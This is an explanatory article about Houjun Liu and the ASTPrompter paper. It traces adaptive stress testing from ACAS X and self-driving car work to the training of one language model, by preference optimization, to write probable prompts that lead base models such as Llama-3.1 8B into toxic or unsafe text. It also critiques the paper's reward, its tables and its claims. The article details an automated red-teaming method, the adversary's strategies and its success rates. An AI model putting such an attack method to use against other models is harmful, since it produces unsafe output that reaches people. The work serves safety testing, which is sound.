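# Houjun Liu and ASTPrompter: searching for likely prompts that make language models fail

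## Houjun Liu, red-teaming and the aviation method behind ASTPrompter

Houjun (Jack) Liu is a master's student at Stanford University who works on language models. He co-wrote ASTPrompter, which presents a method for training one language model to attack another by finding text that the target model rates as probable but that leads it to produce toxic or unsafe output. AST stands for adaptive stress testing, a technique that researchers at NASA, Stanford and other institutions used to find ways an aircraft collision-avoidance system might fail. A Stanford group later applied it to self-driving cars.

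The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page lists Liu as an M.S. candidate working on "adaptive architectures and runtime safeguards for language models". Runtime safeguards act while a model is in use, whereas ASTPrompter tests a model beforehand. Much of his published work is not about safety. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) found in *Drop Dropout on Single Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that language models that see their training data only once do better without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The csauthors.net bibliography *Houjun Liu* also lists work on a language-model tool that advises pilots and a grammatical analysis of CHILDES, a database of children's speech.

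Liu developed ASTPrompter with colleagues, including its first author, Amelia Hardy, who directs industry partnerships at the Stanford center. The first version, *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024), lists Hardy and Liu as equal contributors in a footnote. The conference version, *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has six authors, with Hardy again first. It appeared in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a computational linguistics conference.

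The last author listed on both versions is Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics who co-directs the center and co-wrote the main papers on AST. He also leads a related project funded by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The organisation's profile *Mykel Kochenderfer* describes the project as an automated framework for evaluating large language models with AST. Schmidt Sciences at first listed it under AI Safety Science, a programme that opened in February 2025 with 27 projects, according to the announcement *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The first version of ASTPrompter came out seven months before the programme opened.

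### Red-teaming a model that only continues text

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that its developers can fix the faults. People can do this by hand or automate it. Hardy and colleagues describe several families of automated methods. Some mutate prompts, or use a second language model to reason about better ones, without looking inside the target model. Others use the target's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input affects the output. A third group trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Some attacks take place over several turns of dialogue.

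ASTPrompter argues that most of this work rewards an attack for succeeding, regardless of how likely anyone is to encounter it, so the winning prompts are often nonsense. The paper acknowledges that some earlier dialogue attacks are fairly fluent, but it doesn't consider fluency enough. Red-teaming exists to find risky situations before they arise, so the paper argues it should concentrate on those that can arise without an attacker.

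ASTPrompter attacks base models. The 2024 version attacked GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. A base model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text, mostly from the web. It hasn't been tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests, so an attacker has no refusal to get around. Web text includes abuse, crime reports and violent stories, and Hardy and colleagues point out that a model trained on it can drift into toxic text during ordinary sampling, sometimes from a harmless opening. An attack on such a model is therefore less like a trick question than a turn in a conversation that leads to toxic text.

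### The most likely path to a failure

Engineers who test aircraft and cars had already found that some real failures teach designers little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, observe that in many domains a tester can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the line at the last moment and cause a crash that no driving software could avoid. A search for crashes alone can keep returning cases like that, so they look for the most probable failure, given a model of how the surroundings behave.

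Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add another use for it. If a search has found the most likely failure, that failure's probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other. The bound applies to each path separately, so many improbable paths can still add up to a considerable risk. It also doesn't hold if the search has found only a local optimum, which the authors acknowledge can happen.

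AST needs a simulator and an agent. The simulator contains the system under test together with its environment, and moves forward in discrete time steps. At each step the agent picks a disturbance, which can be anything random in the environment: a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of direction, a pilot's decision to climb. A probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance in the current state. Write $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ for the state of the simulator, $T$ for the last step and $E$ for the set of failure states. The task is then

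$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E.$$

In words: of all the paths that end in failure, find the one whose steps have the highest joint probability.

A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect the largest total reward, so Lee and colleagues had to restate the task as a reward:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

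Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. For two aircraft, $d$ is the distance between them at their closest point.

The logarithm is there because the agent adds its rewards up, while the probability of a whole path is a product. Since $\log a + \log b = \log ab$, the sum of the logs is the log of the product. And since the logarithm always rises when its argument rises, the path with the largest sum is also the path with the largest product. (Lee and colleagues put this step down to the convexity of the logarithm, which is a slip: the function is concave, and the step needs only that it keeps rising.)

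Suppose two three-step paths both end in a collision. The disturbances on the first have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and those on the second have probability 0.2 each. The first path has a probability of 0.0025 and a log sum of about −5.99, while the second has 0.008 and −4.83. The agent gets a higher reward for the second path because the one very unlikely step on the first outweighs its two likelier ones.

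The terminal rewards determine what the agent pursues first. If the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ were small, a highly probable flight without a collision could earn more reward than a collision. With a wide gap, the agent first finds a failure and then tries to make it more probable. The reward for a crash does not depend on its severity. A tester with no good measure of miss distance can substitute a large constant penalty, but Lee and colleagues say that a suitable measure can greatly speed up the search, because it distinguishes near misses from attempts that came nowhere close to failure.

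None of this requires access to the system's internal state, which the testers could not read because they received the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program. They had the agent choose random seeds, the numbers that initialise a random number generator, instead of choosing manoeuvres directly. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the agent can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there. The testers used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of choices, favours branches that have earned high rewards so far, sometimes explores branches it has rarely tried, and finishes each run with random choices.

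### Near misses in simulated airspace

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the older TCAS. Both systems monitor nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. In the test, failure meant a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

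In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft that both carried ACAS X. The starting positions and the probabilities of the pilots' manoeuvres came from a statistical model fitted to radar data from across US airspace. The agent steered the aircraft by choosing among the manoeuvres in that model. Once ACAS X issued an instruction, the simulated pilots followed it exactly in the vertical direction, starting five seconds after a first instruction and normally three seconds after a later one. The sensors had no noise. With 2,000 search iterations per encounter, the agent found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters.

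The 18 per cent figure is not a collision rate, because the encounters began from positions likely to lead to trouble and the agent was trying to cause a collision. In the largest conventional simulation study that Lee and colleagues cite, with some 75 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision probability of about 3.6 in 10,000. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, since the search may have missed a collision.

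Several of the 18 were caused by timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first instruction but before the pilot began to respond. The pilot then started the climb from below the other aircraft, and when the software reversed its instruction, the response delay left too little time. This case is useful to designers because it combines a normal human delay with a badly timed crossing.

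Other cases were much stranger. In one encounter, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended steeply, a combination the authors call operationally very rare. In other cases, pilots flew hard against the instruction before obeying it. In others still, two aircraft were approaching in level flight, safely separated, when one accelerated vertically towards the other just before they passed. The authors consider these last cases even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the traffic alerts that real pilots get well before any instruction.

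So a search for the most likely failure can return a very unlikely one. This is partly a good sign, since the system may have no likely failures left to find. But what counts as "likely" also depends on the probability model. The objective also takes the starting position as given, and in a related experiment the authors could not tell whether aircraft would ever get into the position from which one collision began.

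The finding with the clearest practical importance came from the three-aircraft tests. The search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, with half as many iterations and a simpler scheme for placing the aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The software then told all three to keep to the same vertical rate, and they closed on one another without gaining separation. The development team already knew of the fault, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. Finding it independently is decent evidence that the method finds real problems, though not that it finds new ones.

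Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with random simulation on the same laptop for the same length of time. Random simulation found no near mid-air collisions at any time limit, while the tree search found more as the limit rose. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the agent when only one of them failed. In 2,700 encounters in each direction, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. This fits the conventional studies, which found ACAS X safer.

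The authors belonged to the ACAS X validation team and reported their results to the developers to guide design changes and help assess the risk. They write that understanding the remaining collision risk was also important for certification. The NASA record of *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes simulated stress testing as one of several approaches to analysing near mid-air collisions. Conventional simulations, which put the risk 17 to 54 per cent below that of TCAS, covered far more encounters, so AST should not get the credit for the certificate. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on 20 September 2018. Researchers have since run AST on a version of ACAS X for small drones, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* records.

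### From cockpits to crosswalks

Researchers began applying AST to self-driving cars in 2018. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) describes that work in full. They simulated a car approaching a crosswalk with one or two pedestrians. The agent controlled both the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors, so it could search for failures caused by either. The probabilities had a less rigorous basis than the radar model. The researchers assumed that pedestrians on average hold their course, chose the spread around that average themselves, and left a more realistic model to later work.

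They also replaced the tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is closer to what ASTPrompter does. In each of three scenarios, the network found a more probable collision in fewer simulator steps. In the first scenario it took about 800,000 steps, while the tree search took 491 million. The authors say the network always needed less than 1 per cent of the steps, but their figures for the second scenario are 800,000 and 1.85 million, which is about 43 per cent.

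The pedestrian was at fault in two of the three collisions, and the authors concede that such cases do not help a designer improve the car. The third exposed a real weakness in the driving software, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The authors suggest extending its sensing range beyond the edge of the road. The unhelpful cases arose because the authors had counted every collision as a failure. They propose counting only those for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal account of blame on the road. Adding probability to the search had removed one kind of irrelevant failure but not this one, because the agent pursues whatever the tester has defined as failure, however loosely.

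### Putting a number on how likely a text is

To use AST on language, Hardy and colleagues needed a counterpart to the radar model, one that gives the probability of a piece of text. A language model already does this, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow gives the probability of the passage. But each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a long, natural paragraph gets a far lower probability than a short burst of nonsense.

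Perplexity deals with this by averaging over the tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

The sum is the same total of log probabilities that the aircraft agent collected step by step. Dividing by $n$ adjusts for the text's length, and the minus sign reverses the scale, so a lower perplexity means a more probable text.

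If a text has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/8, the probability of the whole text is 1/4,096, whose natural logarithm is −8.32. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives a log perplexity of 2.08. The perplexity itself is 8, the same as if the model were choosing each token from eight equally likely options. If one of the four tokens instead has a probability of only 1 in 8,000, the perplexity rises to about 45 and its logarithm to 3.81. One very unlikely token in four is enough to make the whole text unlikely, just as one very unlikely manoeuvre makes a whole flight path unlikely. Strings of gibberish consist almost entirely of such tokens.

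The ASTPrompter papers report the logarithm, so a difference of 1 means that each token is about 2.7 times less probable on geometric average. Small gaps in a table can therefore reflect large differences in probability.

Perplexity also depends on the model and on whatever came before the text. A line of forum slang may have much lower perplexity under a model trained on many forums than under one trained only on encyclopedias. Hardy and colleagues take their probabilities from the defender, the model under test, so by a likely prompt they mean one the defender could easily have generated, whether or not a person would type it.

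## How ASTPrompter trains one model to attack another

Once the defender supplies the probabilities, the other parts of AST have simple counterparts in text. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the adversary's next passage, and a failure is a continuation by the defender that a classifier scores as toxic or unsafe. In one sample attack that Hardy and colleagues print, the conversation opens with "Mondays, am I right?" and the adversary goes on to complain about tax breaks for corporations and the rich. The defender continues from there, and the two models take turns extending the same text for a fixed number of turns. Both are base models, so neither has the role of user or assistant.

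Because the testers take the probabilities from the defender, they don't have to build a model of what people write, but they need access to those probabilities throughout training. The authors therefore trained only against models they could run on their own machines, whereas the ACAS X testers could work with a compiled program.

### The reward

For a conversation $s$ and a passage $a$ of $n$ tokens from the adversary, Hardy and colleagues use a reward that amounts to

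$$R = \alpha\,C_{\text{reply}} + \zeta\,C_{\text{both}} + \frac{\gamma}{n}\ln p(a \mid s).$$

$C_{\text{reply}}$ and $C_{\text{both}}$ are classifier scores between 0 and 1, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability the defender assigns to the passage. The weights $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts.

The first term rewards the adversary when the defender's reply is itself toxic or unsafe. The second scores the passage and the reply together, because two harmless pieces of text can be harmful when joined. For example, the adversary might write "The people I'd get rid of first are" and the defender might add "the ones next door". But the second term also rewards the adversary for abuse that it writes itself, so the score can be high even if the defender continues politely.

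The third term is the negative log perplexity of the adversary's passage, multiplied by the perplexity weight $\gamma$. It is never positive, so it penalizes improbable text. At $\gamma = 0.25$, each extra point of log perplexity lowers the reward by a quarter of a point. The defender's reply needs no such penalty because the defender produces it by ordinary sampling.

The numbers below are invented, with $\alpha = \zeta = 1$. Prompt B is slightly more effective than prompt A but much less probable.

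| | Log perplexity | Score of reply | Score of prompt and reply | $R$ at $\gamma = 0$ | $R$ at $\gamma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| Prompt B | 6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.40 |

With no weight on probability, B scores higher than A, 1.9 to 1.7. At $\gamma = 0.25$, the penalty is 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B, so A scores higher, 0.95 to 0.40. The order flips at a $\gamma$ of about 0.07, where B's advantage of 0.2 in harm equals the penalty for its three extra points of log perplexity. A three-point difference means that the defender's geometric mean probability per token is about 20 times as high for A as for B.

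For their GPT-2 experiments, the authors set $\alpha = 1$, $\zeta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ so that the three terms would contribute roughly evenly. They later varied $\gamma$ and used 0.25 in their main comparison on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They had no theoretical basis for choosing the weights, and they leave that question to future work.

### Seven comparisons from each opening

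The conversations start from real Reddit text. Liu and colleagues took 3,103 samples from a collection distributed with the research toolkit ConvoKit, and used 60 per cent for training, 10 per cent for development and 30 per cent for testing. They kept only openings that the classifier scored below 0.5, so that any harmful reply would be due to the adversary rather than the opening. They chose this collection partly because earlier researchers had described it as mostly non-toxic text that can still lead a model into unsafe output. The openings may therefore be easier to attack from than harmless text in general.

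The adversary begins as a copy of a base model. Given an opening, it writes two passages, and the defender replies to each. The training program computes $R$ for both and records which passage won. It then continues both conversations, including the one with the losing passage, and the adversary writes two new passages in each. The first turn yields one ranked pair, the second yields two and the third yields four:

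$$1 + 2 + 4 = 7.$$

Each opening produces seven comparisons, from 14 passages and 14 replies. A fourth turn would raise that to 15 comparisons, so each added turn roughly doubles the computation.

The tree search in the aircraft tests concentrated on promising branches to find the best path. ASTPrompter extends every branch equally because it uses the tree to collect training examples. The adversary's weights store what it learns, so once trained it can attack openings it has never seen, whereas the aircraft search returned a flight path from one starting position.

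After a round of comparisons, the program updates the adversary and grows new trees with the updated model. Researchers call this online training. Hardy and colleagues rejected offline training, which collects all the pairs before training begins, for two reasons. A fixed set of pairs can't show how the defender responds to an adversary that keeps improving. Collecting the pairs would also require knowing beforehand which prompts elicit unsafe text, which is what red-teaming is meant to discover.

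### Learning from ranked pairs

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of answers. A person picks the better answer, and training makes answers like it more probable. ASTPrompter uses the reward instead of a person to pick the better passage, which is the one that leads to more harm, is more probable, or better balances the two.

The authors make the update with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y^+$ for the winning passage and $y^-$ for the losing one. Let $p_\theta$ be the adversary's current probability for a passage, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the base model from which it started. IPO first computes

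$$h = \ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

and then adjusts the adversary to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The quantity $h$ measures how far the adversary has shifted towards the winner compared with the original model. At the start the two models are identical, so $h = 0$. The loss is lowest when $h = 1/(2\beta)$ and rises on either side of that target. A larger $\beta$ makes the target smaller, which keeps the adversary closer to the original.

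The authors used $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the target 50. This target applies to whole passages, so the change per token can be much smaller. If each passage had 50 tokens, the adversary could reach the target by raising the log probability of every winning token by 0.5 and lowering that of every losing token by 0.5. Each token would become about 1.6 times more or less probable.

The best-known alternative is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which also learns from ranked pairs. Hardy and colleagues prefer IPO because, as they describe it, DPO assumes that the rankings come rationally from a single objective, while IPO needs only the correct order within each pair. They think this makes IPO a better fit for a reward with several aims. But once the testers have fixed $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$, the reward is a single number and DPO could use the resulting rankings too, which weakens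 the argument.

Their more convincing reason is that IPO limits how far the adversary can move from the original model, so it can learn to attack while staying fluent, as a search for probable text requires. DPO's loss keeps falling as $h$ grows, so if one kind of passage wins every time, DPO keeps pushing the adversary towards it, whereas IPO stops at a target value of $h$.

The loss depends only on which of the two passages has the higher reward, not on the size of the difference. In the invented example, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.55 at $\gamma = 0.25$ and by 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.1$, but the update would be the same. The perplexity weight therefore affects the adversary only when it changes which passage has the higher reward. When neither passage leads to anything harmful, both classifier scores are close to zero, so perplexity decides nearly all of these comparisons. An adversary that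 rarely provokes a harmful reply therefore learns mostly to write text to which the defender assigns high probability.

Because training uses only the order, the program never has to calculate how a small change in the text would alter the classifier's score. Testers can therefore replace the classifier with any other numerical measure of harm, including one they can't differentiate.

### Where the reward departs from AST

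Lee and colleagues set a wide gap between their terminal rewards, which gave failure priority over probability. ASTPrompter has no such gap, and its reward trades harm against probability at a rate set by $\gamma$.

As a result, a harmless exchange can earn a higher reward than a failure. In another invented pair, again with $\alpha = \zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, a bland passage with log perplexity 2 and both scores at 0.05 earns −0.40. A passage with log perplexity 7 that leads to an unsafe reply, with both scores at 0.6, earns −0.55. Training would therefore push the adversary toward the bland passage. In AST, the failure would earn more if the terminal rewards were far enough apart.

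Hardy and colleagues argue in an appendix that their reward behaves much like the original. While the text is harmless, the classifier terms are close to zero, so the reward depends mostly on the probability term. When the text becomes highly toxic, the classifier terms dominate, much as the terminal reward does in AST. They add that the probability term has no lower limit in theory but should stay moderate, because the adversary generates its passages by sampling and so shouldn't produce wildly improbable ones.

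How well this holds depends on the weights. With the GPT-2 settings, the classifier terms can differ by at most 1.5 between two passages, and canceling that difference would take a gap of 15 in log perplexity, so an extreme failure will almost always score higher than a harmless exchange. If $\gamma$ rises to 0.25 and the other weights stay the same, a gap of 6 is enough, and much smaller gaps can determine whether a borderline failure or a near miss scores higher.

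The classifier's score replaces the miss distance in the original reward, so a reply that scores 0.4 earns the adversary more than one that scores 0.05, even though neither counts as a failure. The adversary gets no extra reward for crossing 0.5, the score at which the testers begin to count a failure. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 earns the same as a rise from 0.20 to 0.22. The two models also continue the conversation until the last turn, even after a failure, whereas a simulated flight stops at a collision.

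Another difference is that AST sums the log probabilities over the whole path, while ASTPrompter averages them over the tokens of one passage. If two passages of 10 and 40 tokens both have a log perplexity of 3, their total log probabilities are −30 and −120. A sum would strongly favour the shorter passage, while the average is the same for both.

Averaging stops the adversary from gaining just by writing less, but it also dilutes the effect of an improbable word in a long passage. A token with a log probability of −12 adds 1.2 to the log perplexity of a 10-token passage but only 0.3 to that of a 40-token one. The passage with the lowest perplexity is also not necessarily the most probable, so ASTPrompter lacks the bound that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer described, in which the probability of the most likely failure limits the probability of every other.

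The aircraft agent also tried to maximise its total reward over the whole flight, whereas ASTPrompter ranks each pair of passages by the replies that immediately follow them. A harmless remark therefore gets no credit for leading to an unsafe reply two turns later. The adversary does train on later turns, but it gets no direct reward for planning ahead.

### Three versions and the loss of weak supervision

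Hardy and colleagues posted the first version, with its two GPT-2 defenders, on 12 July 2024. Its subtitle called the method "weakly supervised" because the adversary received some help during training. The researchers took prompts already known to elicit toxic text and cut each one in two. They used the first half as the conversation so far and treated the real second half as the winning passage. This let the adversary learn from effective prompts before it could write any.

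This help makes sense because an untrained base model seldom provokes a toxic reply, so ranking its early attempts would teach it little about attacking. But an adversary trained this way doesn't discover everything for itself, which partly conflicts with the argument for online training that a tester should not need to know the dangerous prompts in advance.

A revision in January 2025 extended the tests to larger models, up to Llama-3.1 8B. It measured toxicity with Detoxify, a small classifier trained to detect abusive language. The conference version of November 2025 replaced Detoxify with Llama Guard 3, a language model that checks conversations against a list of safety categories. Llama Guard takes a chat as input, so the authors format the adversary's passage as a user's message and the defender's continuation as an assistant's answer.

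That change redefined failure as unsafe text rather than toxic text. Unsafe text can include politely worded text about a dangerous subject, so success rates from the two versions are not directly comparable, even for the same defender. In the title, "likely toxic prompts" became "low-perplexity unsafe prompts", and "preference-aligned" replaced "weakly supervised". The original paper was by Hardy, Liu, Bernard Lange and Kochenderfer, and the EMNLP version added Duncan Eddy and Allie Griffith as authors.

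The conference version no longer has a section on weak supervision, but a passage about one of the comparison methods still describes the adversary as weakly supervised, and an appendix still sets the probability of using weak supervision at 0.5. The appendix describes the GPT-2 experiments, so the setting may be left over from an earlier draft. The paper doesn't make clear whether the Llama adversary also learned from known toxic prompts or found its attacks without them.

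## What the experiments on open models found

Hardy and colleagues tested all their adversaries in much the same way. The adversary and the defender continued each of the Reddit openings reserved for testing, about 930 before filtering, for three turns. The adversary wrote one passage per turn, so the conversation no longer branched. The defender was an open base model, one whose weights anyone can download, except in one small test on GPT-4o. A classifier scored every reply, and the success rate is the share of replies that scored above 0.5. The researchers also scored each exchange (the adversary's passage and the reply together) and recorded the probability the defender assigned to the adversary's passages. They used a single random seed throughout.

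The sampling settings favoured low perplexity. At each step, the models chose only from the most likely tokens that together held 70 per cent of the probability, and a temperature of 0.7 further favoured the most likely of these. Text from any model therefore tends to have lower perplexity than text written by people, who also use unlikely words.

### Toxic text from small and large models

The most striking result in the January 2025 version came from TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. It gave toxic replies 2.9 per cent of the time when prompted by an untuned copy of itself, and 88.8 per cent when prompted by the trained adversary.

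On Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model in the study, however, training raised the success rate only from 2.2 to 8.0 per cent. A simpler method, which fine-tuned a copy of Llama on known toxic prompts instead of searching for new ones, reached 14.0 per cent.

The classifier may be part of the reason. Detoxify is designed to detect abusive language, but Hardy and colleagues found that Llama's harmful text was often implicit, which they attribute to safeguards in its pretraining. One conversation they print ends by justifying prejudice against a religious group, without a slur or a swear word. In another, a character locks someone in a room and refuses to let them leave. A classifier that mostly responds to abusive wording could easily miss both.

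Yet Llama did produce openly toxic text when an adversary trained on GPT-2 attacked it. This adversary succeeded 45.4 per cent of the time, more than five times the rate of Llama's own adversary. But its prompts had a log perplexity of 4.94, close to the 4.90 of human-written attacks, so they lacked the likelihood that was supposed to set ASTPrompter apart.

### Removing one reward at a time

ASTPrompter tested what each part of the reward contributed by setting its three weights to zero one at a time and retraining the adversary. The tests used GPT-2 XL, with Detoxify as the classifier.

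| Reward | Mean log perplexity | Toxic replies | Toxic exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 3.10 | 33.3% | 85.9% |
| No credit for a toxic reply | 2.89 | 29.1% | 83.8% |
| No credit for a toxic exchange | 2.75 | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| No penalty for improbable text | 3.97 | 74.9% | 93.4% |

At the weights used, removing the perplexity penalty more than doubled the success rate but made each token about 2.4 times less probable on geometric average. The penalty makes prompts more likely on average but doesn't guarantee that any one prompt will be likely. The least probable passage had a log perplexity of 9.91 with the penalty and 6.17 without it.

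Removing the reward for a toxic reply lowered the success rate by only about four percentage points, although that reward looks central to the method. Removing the reward for a toxic exchange, which the adversary can earn by writing something toxic itself, cut the success rate to 4.5 per cent.

The full-reward results suggest that the adversary often wrote the toxic text itself. The classifier flagged 85.9 per cent of exchanges but only 33.3 per cent of replies, so at least half of all exchanges were toxic as a whole even though the reply passed. Some of these may be two harmless halves that became toxic when joined, which is the case the reward term was designed to catch. But the paper also lists profanity, sexual content (often violent) and political topics as the adversary's usual strategies, and the adversary can write the first two on its own.

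The term is reasonable because, if only replies counted, perplexity would decide most early comparisons and the adversary would learn to write bland text. The run without exchange credit fits this explanation, as it had the lowest perplexity of the four. The adversary may need to go through a stage of writing toxic text before it can draw toxic replies. Even so, the trained adversary often tests whether the defender will continue abuse that has already begun, which is a weaker finding than harmless text leading a model to produce toxic text.

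### The Llama results and the two headline figures

The November 2025 version, with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier, reversed the order on Llama. ASTPrompter now came well ahead of fine-tuning.

| Adversary against Llama-3.1 8B | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe replies | Unsafe exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on known toxic prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
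| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Human-written prompts | 4.28 | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Untuned Llama | 3.07 | 2.6% | 2.0% |

AdvPrompter also trains a language model to write attacks. In this comparison, it learned from its own successful prompts, without ranked pairs or training over several turns. It ran with its published default settings, so a version tuned for this task might have done better. The human-written prompts come from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, in which people tried to make chatbots misbehave.

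In the abstract, Hardy and colleagues report a success rate 5.1 times higher on Llama, with inputs 2.1 times more likely. No single rival in the table fits both numbers. Dividing 39.0 by 7.4 gives 5.27, the figure in the results section, so the success claim compares ASTPrompter with fine-tuning. (The introduction has 5.2.) But the fine-tuned model's prompts were slightly more probable than ASTPrompter's. The likelihood claim matches the gap to AdvPrompter:

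$$e^{4.415-3.667} = e^{0.748} \approx 2.1.$$

ASTPrompter had 6.8 times the success rate of AdvPrompter, and its prompts were more likely. It also succeeded more often than fine-tuning, but its prompts were slightly less likely. ASTPrompter did not outperform two of the four baselines on likelihood, so the paper's conclusion that it outperforms every baseline on both likelihood and success is wrong.

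The 2.1 is also a ratio per token, so it compounds over a passage. The paper's conclusion says that ASTPrompter's prompts show almost no change in perplexity from normal text. Their log perplexity was 0.6 higher than that of untuned Llama's prompts, which makes each token about 1.8 times less probable on average and a 20-token passage roughly 160,000 times less probable. ASTPrompter's text is much closer to Llama's ordinary output than AdvPrompter's is, but still some distance from it.

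The AdvPrompter row may also be swapped with the row for the dataset of human-written prompts. The table cites each one's paper beside the other's name, and the row labelled AdvPrompter resembles the one for human-written prompts in the January version. If the rows are swapped, the gap of 2.1 is between ASTPrompter and human-written prompts, which the sampling settings already put at a disadvantage. The gap between ASTPrompter and AdvPrompter would then be about 1.8 per token. ASTPrompter would still have a higher success rate than either.

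Hardy and colleagues also tried the Llama adversary on GPT-4o, a commercial chatbot model from OpenAI. Its success rate was 24.5 per cent, against 3.99 per cent for the baseline. They report both figures in the appendix but don't explain how they presented text meant to be continued to a model designed to follow instructions, so it is hard to know what kind of failure they counted.

### Why the likeliest prompts succeed more often

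Two of the findings seem to conflict. When Liu and coauthors grouped prompts by perplexity, the low-perplexity prompts had the highest success rates, for ASTPrompter and for every baseline. But when they varied the perplexity weight from 0 to 1, the most successful adversaries wrote less probable text. They call the resulting curve an efficient frontier, meaning that along it a tester can raise the success rate only by accepting less probable text.

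The grouping compares prompts from the same adversary, while the frontier compares adversaries with different training. Each adversary can therefore succeed most often with its likeliest prompts, even if the adversary with less likely prompts succeeds more often overall. As an invented example, suppose an adversary trained only for success writes a fifth of its prompts at log perplexity 3, where 90 per cent succeed, and the rest at 6, where 70 per cent succeed. Overall, it succeeds 74 per cent of the time, at a mean log perplexity of 5.4. A second adversary, trained with a perplexity penalty, writes four fifths of its prompts at 3, where 50 per cent succeed, and the rest at 6, where 30 per cent succeed. It succeeds 46 per cent of the time, at a mean of 3.6.

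So a tester can't assume that making a given prompt more probable will make it more effective. Hardy and colleagues point to earlier work in which simple instructions worked best. They also suggest that low-perplexity attacks succeed because the model is more likely to sample them. But more frequent sampling would explain how often such prompts appear, and the success rate already accounts for that frequency.

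Repetition could produce the same pattern. If an adversary repeats an earlier unsafe turn, its text is very probable in context and very likely to draw another unsafe reply. In the GPT-2 run with the full reward, the most probable passage had a log perplexity of 0.009, which means the defender gave its tokens a geometric mean probability of about 99 per cent. Text that predictable usually repeats earlier text. Separating first turns from later ones would show how much of the effect comes from copying.

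### Transfer between models

The authors next trained Llama, Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and TinyLlama each to attack a frozen copy of itself, then set every adversary against every defender. These are the mean unsafe scores of the replies, with the labels as printed:

| Adversary | Against Llama | Against Mistral | Against Qwen | Against TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.227 | 0.205 | 0.238 | 0.223 |
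| Mistral | 0.701 | 0.758 | 0.705 | 0.661 |
| Qwen | 0.231 | 0.217 | 0.249 | 0.245 |
| TinyLlama | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.066 |

Hardy and colleagues read this as evidence that the attacks transfer, especially Mistral's. More notably, the choice of defender makes little difference. Mistral's adversary scores between 0.66 and 0.76 against every defender, while TinyLlama's never scores above 0.07, which is about what untuned Llama scored against itself in the main comparison.

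One explanation is that the adversary's text determines the outcome. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so four different models may all respond to violent or sexual text with more of the same. Llama Guard also receives the adversary's passage when it scores the reply, so an offensive passage may raise the score of a fairly mild reply. If this explanation is right, the TinyLlama adversary failed to learn, and every defender responded to its harmless prompts with harmless text.

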